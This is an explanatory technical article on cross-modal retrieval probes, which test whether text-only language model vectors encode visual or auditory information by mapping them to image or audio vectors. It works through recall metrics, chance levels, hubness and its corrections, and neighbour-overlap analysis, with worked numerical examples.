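# Testing what language models encode by mapping their representations to images or sounds and scoring retrieval

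## Representations, probes and retrieval scores

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Vision and audio models also compute vectors, from pixels and recorded sound. A cross-modal retrieval probe converts the vector for a piece of text into the format of a vision or audio model's vectors, then checks whether the result is closest to the vector for the matching picture or recording. Researchers apply these probes to text-only models, whose training included no images or sounds, to test whether their vectors hold information about how things look or sound.

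A language model trained only on text might learn something about how things look, because people write a great deal about appearances. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes the view that text and images are two "shadows" of one world, and that a powerful enough model could recover the world's structure from either. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the opposite position in 2020, holding that language models "lack the ability to connect utterances to the world". *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) quotes that line as its starting point.

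A model can output "lemons are yellow" simply because the phrase is common in its training text, so its answers are weak evidence of what it encodes. Its vectors are also hard to interpret directly, because no coordinate is labelled "yellow" and, as Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, two models can carry out the same computation with quite different internal coordinates. A probe avoids this problem by comparing whole sets of vectors.

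### From text to a single vector

A representation is the vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer. Layers are the successive stages of a model's computation, and each one computes new vectors from those of the layer below. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes $f_l(x)$ for the representation of input $x$ at layer $l$ of model $f$.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one vector per token at every layer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) describes the result as a three-dimensional array of layers, tokens and features. For a ten-token caption in a model with 12 layers and 768 features, the array holds 92,160 numbers. Most probes take a single vector, in this case of 768 numbers, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a way to combine the token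 vectors.

In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) used the last layer of every model they tested that reads words in context. That layer feeds the model's word predictions, and Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Layer by Layer* that it can become too specialised for that purpose, while layers near the middle often work better for other tasks. Another option is to try every layer and keep the best. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), which compares language models with brain recordings, selects the layer and the merging method together in this way. Such a search needs data separate from the final test, because the best of twelve layers will score well partly by luck on the data used to choose it.

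There are two common rules for merging token vectors. Mean pooling averages them, $\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$, and last-token pooling keeps only $h_T$. The better choice depends on the type of model. In BERT, every token's vector draws on the whole sentence, so mean pooling averages vectors that share the same context. In GPT-type models, a token's vector draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector draws on the full phrase. Li and colleagues average a word's token vectors in BERT-type models and use its last token's vector in the others.

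They then average again, over many Wikipedia sentences that contain the word. This gives one stable vector per word, but it blends the word's different senses. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a flying bat and a baseball bat, which look nothing alike. Ilharco and colleagues instead leave each word in its own caption, so "cat" gets a different representation in every sentence. Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, place every word in the same short phrase, "the sound of" followed by the word, so that no other part of the sentence can affect the comparison.

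### The target model, and why nothing in it changes

The target model is the vision or audio model that represents the images or sounds as vectors. It gives similar vectors to inputs it treats as similar, so the geometry of its vectors can be compared with that of the text vectors. Li and colleagues average the vectors of all their pictures of a concept, while Ilharco and colleagues use vectors that each represent one object in one photograph.

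What a match can mean depends on how the target model was trained. Ngo and Kim distinguish audio models trained only on raw recordings, whose vectors should mostly reflect acoustics, from models trained to name sound events. People supply the names, so the second kind of model also learns human judgements about which noises count as separate events. Target models trained on text raise a larger problem. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images and their captions, so a match between CLIP and a language model could come from the text in both training sets. Li and colleagues therefore report CLIP separately from their main results. The target model also limits what a probe can find. If it gives a ripe and an unripe banana the same vector, no probe built on it can show whether the text vectors for the two differ.

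Both models stay frozen, meaning that their weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while the probe learns. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the usual reason, which is that freezing helps ensure the probe measures the representations as the original training left them. If the pairs of words and pictures could change the language model, it would no longer be a text-only model, and a good score would not be evidence of what it had learned from text alone.

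### The recipe

Studies differ in detail but follow the same five steps.

1. Collect pairs that belong together, such as a word in a caption and the object it names in the photograph, and set some pairs aside for testing.
2. Run each half of every pair through its own frozen model and store the vectors.
3. Fit a small mapping on the training pairs. In the simplest case this is a matrix $W$ that turns a text vector $x$ into an estimate $\hat{y} = Wx$ of the image vector $y$. The fitting procedure may reduce the distance between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, or it may use a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE, which rewards a higher score for the true pair than for mismatched ones.
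4. Apply the finished mapping to the text vectors of the held-out pairs.
5. Compare each mapped vector with every member of a gallery, the set of candidates that includes the correct match, and rank the candidates by similarity.

Only the mapping is trained. The word "probe" refers to the mapping, the data and the test together. As Belinkov notes, a score depends on all three as well as on the model under study.

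The direction of the mapping can vary. Ilharco and colleagues map text to images, while Li and colleagues map images to text and search a gallery of words. Ngo and Kim map both kinds of vector into a common space, using a separate matrix for each.

Similarity in step 5 is usually either the dot product, $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$, or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, while the dot product also tends to give longer vectors higher scores.

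### A worked example

Suppose there are four held-out pairs, each a caption and its photograph, about a sleeping cat, a running cat, a kite and a bus. Every vector has two coordinates, and training on other pairs has produced a mapping that swaps them, $W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$.

| Pair | Text vector | Mapped text vector | Image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping cat | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | (1.00, 0.00) |
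| Running cat | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Kite | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| Bus | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | (−0.60, 0.80) |

All these vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity. The similarity between the first caption and the first photograph is 0.80 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.00 = 0.80. The full table has one row per caption and one column per photograph.

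| Caption | Sleeping cat | Running cat | Kite | Bus | Rank of the correct photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping cat | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Running cat | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Kite | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 3 |

The matching photograph ranks first for two of the four captions, so recall at 1 is 50%. It ranks in the top two for three captions, so recall at 2 is 75%. With raw text vectors instead of mapped ones, only the running cat's photograph would rank first for its caption, and recall at 1 would fall to 25%.

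The choice of similarity measure can also affect retrieval. Doubling the length of the bus photograph's vector, to (−1.20, 1.60), leaves the cosines unchanged, but under the dot product the kite caption now retrieves the bus, and the bus caption retrieves its own photograph.

### Scores and the chance level

The score in the example is what Ilharco and colleagues call instance recall (IR@k), the share of queries for which the exact paired item is among the k nearest candidates. Their category recall (CR@k) only requires at least one of the k nearest candidates to show the right kind of object. The sleeping-cat caption retrieved the wrong photograph, but that photograph also showed a cat, so category recall at 1 in the example is 75%. Comparing the two scores separates information about the kind of object a text mentions from information about the particular scene.

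When the gallery consists of words, researchers usually report precision at k (P@k), a term borrowed from work on automatic translation of single words. In an example from Li and colleagues, the mapping is fitted on apples and bananas and then applied to the image of a lemon. If the nearest word is "lemon", P@1 is 100%. A concept may have several correct names, and any of them counts. Precision at k is a slightly misleading term, because in search-engine research it normally means the share of the first k results that are relevant.

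A raw retrieval score means little without the size of its gallery, because chance depends on the number of candidates. If one of N candidates is correct, a random ranking is equally likely to put it in any place, so it falls within the first k with probability k/N. In the example, chance is 25% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 2, so a recall at 2 of 75% looks rather modest. Ngo and Kim accept a correct answer among the top three of 144 sound classes, so chance is 3/144, or about 2.1%. The gallery of Li and colleagues holds 79,059 words and phrases, most of them added only to make the search harder. For a concept with one name, chance at k = 100 is about 0.13%.

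If m of the N candidates show the right kind of object, chance for category recall is m/N at k = 1 and $1 - \binom{N-m}{k} / \binom{N}{k}$ for larger k, rather than k/N. In the example, each of the two cat captions has two acceptable photographs, so average chance at k = 1 is 37.5% for category recall, compared with 25% for instance recall. With 1,000 image patches in the gallery, Ilharco and colleagues put random instance recall at 0.1% and random category recall at 6%.

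Some studies use a more lenient measure, pairwise accuracy, which is how often the correct item ranks above one random competitor. Chance is 50% regardless of the gallery's size. A correct item ranked 101st among 79,059 ranks above more than 99.8% of its competitors but contributes nothing to P@100. Li and colleagues prefer P@k for this reason.

### Unseen categories

Held-out pairs can test a mapping on seen or unseen categories. A test on seen categories uses new captions and photographs of kinds of object that appeared in the mapping's training pairs, such as cats. A test on unseen categories uses kinds of object that those pairs left out. "Unseen" refers only to the mapping's training. The language model's training text normally contains the word many times, and the target model may well have been trained on pictures of the object.

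The unseen test is harder because a mapping can pass the seen test by memorizing its training pairs. A linear map on 768-dimensional vectors can send up to 768 linearly independent vectors to any targets. With 500 categories and one such vector for each, it can fit the true pairs perfectly, but it can also perfectly fit false ones, such as "cat" with buses and "kite" with dogs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares such a mapping to a dictionary. If English and Spanish word vectors had no common structure, a linear map could still reproduce the word pairs in its training data, but it could not translate a new word.

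Suppose a linear map sends the text vectors for "horse" and "stripes" to the matching image vectors, but was not fitted on "zebra". Suppose also that the text vector for "zebra" is the sum of the other two. A linear map preserves sums, so it must send "zebra" to the sum of the image vectors for horses and stripes. It finds the zebra photographs only if the same relation holds among the image vectors. Gideoni and colleagues prove more generally that a linear map carrying every concept's vector in one model to its counterpart in another exists exactly when every linear relation among the first model's vectors also holds among the second's. Successful retrieval is therefore evidence of shared structure only when the categories were not used to fit the map.

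The strength of that evidence depends on how the categories are split between training and test data. If "male speech" is in the training data and "female speech" is held out, the mapping needs to generalise only slightly, and a random split will separate many such pairs of similar categories.

### Why the mapping is small

A more powerful mapping would raise the score on the training pairs, and perhaps on the test pairs, but it would make the score harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A large network could take in a vector that merely identifies the word "lemon" and learn for itself what lemons look like, so the score would reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the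 representation encodes. To measure how much the probe can learn by itself, researchers also train it on deliberately mismatched pairs, which is called a control task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result for a different comparison, between a network's inner workings and an algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, so a successful match using such a map carries no information.

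"Small" refers more to the mapping's form than to its number of parameters. A plain matrix from 768 to 2,048 dimensions has about 1.6 million parameters. Li and colleagues restrict the mapping further, to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate and reflect the space but cannot stretch it (the coordinate swap in the example is one). There is also a theoretical reason to use a linear map plus a shift, which is that it allows for differences of coordinates and little else. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer representations of two language models with identical outputs differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift.

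Belinkov reports that Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue against preferring small probes, on the grounds that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. They have a point for that purpose, because a linear mapping misses whatever the model encodes nonlinearly, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent. But the question about text-only models is whether the representation contains the colour, or something that varies with it, before the probe adds anything. A strong enough probe can supply the colour itself from a text vector that merely identifies the word "lemon", so a small mapping tested on unseen categories comes much closer to answering that question.

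## Mapping word vectors to images, 2013 to 2017

Early mappings between text and images used static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the popular skip-gram method in 2013. It trains a small network to predict the words near a given word, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *DeViSE*, by Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), for example, the nine terms nearest to "tiger shark" were "shark" and eight kinds of shark.

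Researchers began mapping between word vectors and image vectors so that image classifiers could name objects they had not been trained on. A classifier learned a fixed list of labels from labelled photographs, which were much harder to find than text for rare objects. A mapping from image vectors to word vectors makes every word that has a vector a possible label, including words for unseen categories. Researchers call this zero-shot learning. *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues, 2013) compares it to recognising a Segway after only reading a description of one.

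### Naming unseen objects

Socher and colleagues mapped image vectors of 12,800 numbers to word vectors of 50 using a single matrix, chosen to minimize the squared distance between each mapped image and its label's word vector. (*Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 textbook, describes a version of the model with a hidden layer.) They used tiny photographs of ten kinds of object and left two kinds out of the training data. When the two unseen labels were the only options, accuracy exceeded 80% for some pairs, where chance was 50%.

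The score depended heavily on which two categories were left out of training. The mapping worked well when these were cats and trucks, since the training data still contained the similar categories of dogs and cars. Accuracy fell close to chance when cats and dogs were both left out, because none of the other eight categories was similar enough to either.

DeViSE was a much larger test. Frome and colleagues, who worked at Google, trained on 1,000 categories of photograph and tested on up to 20,841 others. They too mapped images to words with a matrix, but they replaced the squared error with a ranking loss. For an image vector $x_i$, the word vector $y_i$ of its label and the word vectors $y_j$ of other labels, the loss is

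$$\sum_{j \neq i} \max\left(0,\; 0.1 - y_i^\top W x_i + y_j^\top W x_i\right).$$

DeViSE's training loss reaches zero once the correct label scores at least 0.1 higher than every wrong one. Training with squared error instead gave about half the accuracy. Frome and colleagues believe this is because squared error only pulls each mapped image towards the right word, without accounting for wrong words that are closer. Late in training they also adjusted the vision network, which added 1 to 3 percentage points, so DeViSE was not strictly a probe of two frozen models.

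The study also included a control that replaced the word vectors with random ones. This made little difference on seen categories, because a mapping can memorize arbitrary pairs. With 500-dimensional vectors, P@1 was 53.2% for the real word vectors and 52.4% for the random ones. The random vectors did much worse on unseen categories, because a random vector for "pineapple" holds no information about pineapples.

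DeViSE used a vision network trained on human labels. Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni (2014), in *Is this a wampimuk?*, asked whether the method needed such high-quality vectors. They built image vectors by counting small visual patterns, without any labels, and word vectors by counting which words occur near each other in 2.7 billion tokens of text. They compared four mappings from images to words, using 71 seen and 19 unseen categories. In a gallery of 90 words, where chance was 1.1%, a linear mapping fitted by least squares reached a P@1 of 2.4% and a network with one hidden layer reached 3.9%. At k = 20 the linear mapping did nearly as well as the network, with 55.0% against 58.2%.

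The table gives the main scores for unseen categories. All of these mappings run from images to words.

| Study | Form of the mapping | Gallery | P@1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socher and colleagues | Matrix, squared error | 2 unseen labels | Above 80% for some pairs | 50% |
| Frome and colleagues | Matrix, ranking loss | 1,589 unseen labels | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| Frome and colleagues | Matrix, ranking loss | 20,841 unseen labels | 0.8% | 0.005% |
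| Lazaridou and colleagues | One hidden layer, cosine loss | 90 seen and unseen labels | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | One hidden layer, cosine loss | About 9,500 seen and unseen labels | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The scores are far too low for practical image labelling, but most are many times higher than chance. DeViSE's score of 6.0% is about 95 times chance, and its 0.8% in the largest gallery is more than 150 times chance. The word vectors therefore share some structure with the image vectors.

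It is less clear whether the shared structure reflects what objects look like. Lazaridou and colleagues also mapped words to images, using 34 objects, and the correct object ranked about sixth on average. Among the errors, "dishwasher" retrieved a corkscrew and "potato" retrieved corn. The word vector for "dishwasher" draws on neighbours such as "fridge" and "oven", and the web photographs often show objects in their usual surroundings. A kitchen word can therefore match a kitchen photograph even if its vector holds nothing about the object's shape.

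### Ridge regression

The standard mapping of the period was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let the columns of $X$ be the image vectors of the training pairs and the columns of $Y$ the matching word vectors. Ridge regression chooses

$$W = \arg\min_W \; \|WX - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights smaller, which reduces the risk of fitting accidents of the training data. Unlike a neural network, the problem has an exact solution, $W = YX^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$, so the fit needs no step-by-step training. To map from words to images, one exchanges $X$ and $Y$.

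Ridge regression is simple and fast, but it causes the same few candidates to keep turning up as neighbours of very different queries. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) noticed this in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*. These candidates are called hubs, and a space's tendency to contain them is called hubness.

### Why squared error produces hubs

A regression fitted by squared error pulls its predictions toward the mean. Suppose one coordinate of the word vectors is +1 for half the words and −1 for the rest, and a visual feature goes with +1 three times out of four. For images with that feature, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, a value that no word has. The less information an image gives about the coordinate, the closer the best prediction is to the mean, which is 0 here.

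Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, give the general argument. In an ordinary least-squares fit the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so on the training data each coordinate satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{Var}(y - \hat{y}).$$

If the fit is imperfect, the last term is positive, so the predictions must vary less than the correct values. The proof covers only training data and regression without a ridge penalty, but Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni observed the same loss of variance in test vectors mapped with ridge regression. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) proves a related result for ridge regression with any $\lambda$, including zero. On the training data, the mapped vectors never spread further along their widest direction than the correct vectors do along theirs,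 so lowering the penalty cannot remove the shrinkage.

The effect on retrieval follows from the formula for distance. The squared distance between a mapped query $\hat{y}$ and a candidate $c$ is

$$\|\hat{y} - c\|^2 = \|\hat{y}\|^2 + \|c\|^2 - 2\,\hat{y} \cdot c.$$

For a given query, $\|\hat{y}\|^2$ is the same for every candidate. The dot product $\hat{y} \cdot c$ measures how well a candidate fits the query. The term $\|c\|^2$ does not depend on the query and favours candidates near the origin, which is the mean if the researcher has centred the data. Halving every mapped query halves the dot products but leaves $\|c\|^2$ unchanged, so closeness to the origin has more influence on the ranking.

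With three candidates, A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (0.5, 0.5), a query at (1.6, 0) is nearest to A, and a query at (0, 1.6) is nearest to B. If the regression shrinks the queries to (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), both are nearest to C, at a squared distance of 0.34 compared with 1.44 for the correct answer. C has become a hub, although neither query points closely in its direction.

Hubs arise slightly differently with cosine similarity, because shortening a vector does not change its cosines. Uncentred word vectors usually have a non-zero mean, and predictions that shrink towards it also turn towards its direction. Candidates that point the same way as the mean then become hubs. High dimensionality worsens the problem. Dinu and colleagues explain that as the number of dimensions grows, the similarities between vectors bunch around a single value, so a candidate's slightly higher similarity to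 predictions in general can decide the ranking.

### How much retrieval suffers

The usual measure of hubness is $N_k(c)$, the number of queries that have candidate $c$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Dinu and colleagues computed it for a translation task with 1,500 English test words and a gallery of 200,000 Italian words, where the mean of $N_{20}(c)$ is 0.15. The most frequent candidate appeared in 11 lists of 20 neighbours when the queries were the true Italian vectors, and in more than 40 when they were mapped English vectors. Many hubs were rare, irrelevant strings, such as the date "11/09/2002", which was the nearest neighbour of "backwardness". In a test that mapped images to words, the maximum rose from 35 lists to 190.

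In 2015, Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni measured how much hubs, which they defined as candidates with an $N_{20}$ above 5, harmed image labelling. With ridge regression, 55.8% of the top answers were hubs, compared with 7.8% when the correct word vectors were used as queries. Replacing ridge regression with a ranking loss similar to DeViSE's reduced the share of hubs to 21.6% and raised P@1 in a gallery of 5,100 labels from 1.1% to 1.9%. In translation, the same change raised P@1 from 29.7% to 38.4%.

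Reducing hubs helped translation proportionally less than image labelling, but translation remained far more accurate. Image labelling also suffered from what Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni call pollution. Even with the ranking loss, 88% of the test images received a label from the training data, although every correct answer was an unseen category. A mapping trained to produce vectors near the training words tends to keep doing so for new images. DeViSE had shown the same bias when adding its 1,000 training labels to the gallery of 1,589 unseen ones cut P@1 from 6.0% to 0.8%.

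To fix this, they created image vectors for the other words. For "dolphin", they averaged the image vectors of the nearest training words, such as "whale", "orca" and "porpoise", and added the result to the training pairs. This raised P@1 to 3.7%, and choosing better wrong answers for the ranking loss raised it to 5.6%. That was about five times the score of ridge regression on the same word and image vectors, so a low retrieval score can reflect a poorly trained mapping.

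### Correcting for hubs

Shigeto and colleagues proposed reversing the direction of the mapping. If the queries are images, they map the candidate words into the image space and search there. The mapping then shrinks the candidates while the queries keep their full spread, so differences in the candidates' lengths matter less. In a test on animal photographs with 40 seen and 10 unseen categories, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 41.3% (chance is 10%), and hubness nearly disappeared. Their theoretical argument assumes normally distributed vectors, which real vectors are not, but the gain appeared in every task they tried. By the same reasoning, a probe that uses words to search a gallery of images should map the images into the text space.

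Other corrections keep the mapping and change how the search ranks candidates. Dinu and colleagues chose the candidate for which the query ranked highest among all the queries, rather than the candidate nearest to the query. A hub is close to many queries, so most of them rank low for it. In a gallery of 5,000 words, P@1 for labelling images rose from 1.0% to 1.5%. For retrieving images from words, it rose from 0.6% to 2.2%. Chance was 0.02% in both directions.

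The correction that became standard is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced for translating words. It subtracts from each similarity a measure of how crowded the surroundings of the two vectors are:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(\hat{y}, c) = 2\cos(\hat{y}, c) - r(\hat{y}) - r(c).$$

Here $r(\hat{y})$ is the average cosine between the mapped query and its K nearest candidates, and $r(c)$ is the average cosine between the candidate and its K nearest mapped queries. For a single query, $r(\hat{y})$ is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect their order, as *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) points out. The correction comes from $r(c)$, which is large for hubs.

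Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with the correct word, so plain search returns the hub. If $r(c)$ is 0.68 for the hub and 0.50 for the correct word, their corrected scores, leaving out $r(\hat{y})$, are 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 and 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.80. The corrected search therefore returns the correct word.

Conneau and colleagues tested CSLS with galleries of 200,000 words or sentences. CSLS raised P@1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for translating English words into Spanish, from 22.1% to 29.3% for English into Esperanto, and from 53.5% to 69.5% for matching Italian sentences to their English translations. The results were essentially the same for K = 5, 10 and 50, so the researchers used 10. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, still treats that value as standard practice. These gains are for translation and do not show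 how much CSLS would help with images.

Their mapping was an orthogonal matrix, the kind Li and colleagues later used for images. It preserves lengths and so cannot shrink the queries, but CSLS still helped, which suggests that shrinkage is not the only source of hubs. Because CSLS and the rank-based correction also use the other queries in the test, the answer to one query can change when the others change. Studies that use different corrections or query sets are therefore hard to compare.

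### Which features do word vectors miss?

All of this work aimed to label images or translate words more accurately. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, instead asked which properties of objects word vectors encode. Their evidence came from lists of features that people had written down for familiar things, such as "has whiskers" or "is a tool", and they used no image vectors. The main set covered 597 concepts and 775 features, with each feature applying to at least five concepts.

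They trained a separate linear classifier for each feature to predict from a word's vector whether the feature applied. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the concepts that have the feature and includes few that don't. They tested three sets of static vectors. One came from word2vec, the software that implements skip-gram, and two came from GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together.

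Perceptual features, those that people see, hear, touch, taste or smell, were harder to predict than features about an object's category or use. The difference between the median scores was clearly above zero for two of the three sets of word vectors, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 24.0 percentage points for GloVe vectors from a large web crawl and 7.1 to 20.6 for word2vec. The interval for GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news text was −1.3 to 15.7, which includes zero, so this result is inconclusive.

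The classifiers' performance varied widely between features in the same group. With the web-crawl vectors, they did badly on "is triangular", "is curved" and "is high pitched", but well on "has whiskers", "has a shell" and "is juicy". Many of the well-predicted visual features were parts, such as legs or an engine, possibly because things in the same category tend to have the same parts. A classifier can predict that otters have whiskers from a vector that places "otter" among small mammals, but triangular things have little else in common. The same applies to retrieval scores, because a mapping can often find the right picture from the category alone.

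GloVe and word2vec tended to fail on the same features, with a correlation of 0.83 between their scores. Lucy and Gauthier give two possible explanations. Text may systematically leave out some properties, or the lists of properties that people wrote may be incomplete. If people forgot to write that an object is curved, a classifier that correctly predicts this is marked wrong. Lucy and Gauthier could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

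*A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) reached a similar result using different human data, which described concepts by attributes based on brain research. Word vectors predicted social and cognitive attributes quite accurately, but perceptual and spatial attributes less well. However, the data record how important an attribute is to a concept, not necessarily its value. A word vector could do well on this test by encoding that colour matters for lemons without encoding that lemons are yellow.

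## Whether the mapping or the representation does the work, 2018 to 2020

The early mappings retrieved the right word or picture far more often than chance, but a retrieval score depends on both the mapping and the representation. Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, found that mapped vectors usually resemble the vectors they came from more than the vectors they should match. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can score highly by learning its task from the training data, whatever the representation encodes. In 2020, other researchers used information theory to work out what probes measure.

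### Neighbour overlap

Retrieval compares each mapped vector with the gallery. Collell and Moens instead looked at which mapped vectors end up close to one another. Their measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of nearest neighbours that paired items have in common in two spaces. In their example, the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog", "tiger" and "lion" in one space and "mouse", "tiger" and "lion" in the other. Two of the three agree, so the overlap for "cat" is 2/3. For $N$ pairs of vectors $(v_i, z_i)$ and $K$ neighbours, the average is

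$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| NN_K(v_i) \cap NN_K(z_i) \right|,$$

where $NN_K(v_i)$ is the set of the $K$ items nearest to $v_i$. The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the measure compares lists of neighbours and not coordinates, it works for spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and researchers later used it to compare large language and vision models without any mapping.

Collell and Moens used three collections of paired text and images. From ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they took 9,251 words with more than 50 pictures each. They paired each word's GloVe vector with the average of its image vectors. IAPR TC-12 contains 20,000 photographs with descriptions of one to three sentences. The Wikipedia collection pairs 2,866 sections of articles with one picture each. The image vectors came from two image-recognition networks, ResNet and VGG-128. Only the ImageNet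 words had vectors learned from text alone. For the other two collections, they trained a network to predict the category of each text and used its internal vectors to represent the texts.

They fitted mappings in both directions, mostly with squared error, and measured the overlap on test data with $K = 10$. The table gives the results for linear mappings and ResNet vectors.

| Collection | Direction | Overlap of mapped vectors with input | Overlap of mapped vectors with target |
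|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Text to image | 0.379 | 0.241 |
| IAPR TC-12 | Text to image | 0.480 | 0.200 |
| Wikipedia | Text to image | 0.574 | 0.156 |
| ImageNet | Image to text | 0.681 | 0.262 |
| IAPR TC-12 | Image to text | 0.358 | 0.214 |
| Wikipedia | Image to text | 0.235 | 0.156 |

The mapped vectors shared more neighbours with the input than with the target in every case, including for networks with one hidden layer. Their overlap with the target was still far above chance. It was 15.6% on the 693 Wikipedia test items, where two random lists of ten neighbours would share about 1.4%. The mapping also helped a little, since the original text and image vectors always overlapped less than the mapped vectors and the target did.

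Deeper networks narrowed the gap between overlap with the input and overlap with the target. With three hidden layers, the text-to-image overlaps on ImageNet were 0.274 with the input and 0.270 with the target for ResNet vectors. For VGG-128 vectors, they were 0.254 and 0.256, so the overlap with the target was slightly higher. The overlaps with the target were the same as for a network with one hidden layer, so the gap narrowed only because the extra layers disturbed more of the input's structure.

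### Why the old neighbours survive

Collell and Moens attribute the result to continuity. A continuous mapping sends points that are close enough together to points that are close together. For a linear mapping there is an exact bound,

$$\|Wx - Wx'\| \le s\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $s$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. If "lemon" and "lime" have nearly the same text vector, their mapped vectors will be close too, even if the photographs look quite different to the vision model.

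Continuity is not a complete explanation, because a continuous function can be very steep. A large enough network can fit every training pair exactly, so its outputs have the same neighbours as the targets. This does not happen on new data, because a text vector never fully determines an image vector. Each kind of vector has its own noise, and pictures contain details that text leaves out. A mapping tends to keep two items together when the text provides no basis for separating them. Collell and Moens found that, even on the training data, the neighbour overlap with the target became reasonably large only when the squared error was close to zero.

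They also tested untrained mappings, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. They mapped the vectors into 2,048 dimensions and compared the similarities between words with human ratings of the same pairs. On MEN, a set of relatedness ratings for word pairs, the rank correlation was 0.801 for the original GloVe vectors, 0.798 after a random linear mapping and 0.795 after a random network with one hidden layer.

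For the linear case, the reason is a short calculation. The weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/3, so for a mapping into $d$ dimensions the expected dot product is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Wx)\cdot(Wx')\right] = \frac{d}{3}\; x \cdot x'.$$

Every dot product grows by the same factor on average, and with 2,048 dimensions the deviations are small. The cosines therefore hardly change.

This helps explain the result that prompted the study. In the slides for their talk, Collell and Moens say they had earlier mapped word vectors to image vectors and tested the results on seven sets of human similarity ratings. The mapped, or "imagined", vectors beat the real image vectors on all seven, and vectors from an untrained network did better still. GloVe vectors match human ratings better than ResNet vectors do, even when people rate how similar two things look, where the correlations are 0.606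 and 0.543. A mapped vector that keeps the structure of the text space also keeps this advantage, without gaining any visual information.

### What this means for retrieval scores

A mapping can retrieve every match correctly even if the mapped vectors are still organised like text. Suppose the image vectors are (0, 0) for a lemon, (4, 0) for a tomato, (0, 3) for a yellow ball and (4, 3) for a red ball, where the horizontal coordinate stands for colour and the vertical for kind of object. The lemon's nearest neighbour is the yellow ball, at a distance of 3. Suppose the text predicts colour less well, so the mapping shrinks the colour differences and puts the four words at (1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 3). The nearest neighbour of "lemon" is now "tomato", at a distance of 2. Each mapped word is still 1 away from its own image and at least 3 from any other, so recall at 1 is 100%, but the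 neighbour overlap at $K = 1$ is zero.

In this example, the text vectors encode colour, but less prominently than the image vectors do. Successful retrieval can therefore still be genuine when the overlap is low, although a low overlap rules out the stronger conclusion that the two models organise their representations in the same way.

Neighbour overlap with the input is less informative than neighbour overlap with the target. An orthogonal mapping, such as the one Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used in 2023, leaves all cosines unchanged, so its outputs have exactly the same neighbours as its inputs, even if the text and image spaces are perfect rotations of each other. High overlap with the input is therefore a fault only when overlap with the target is low.

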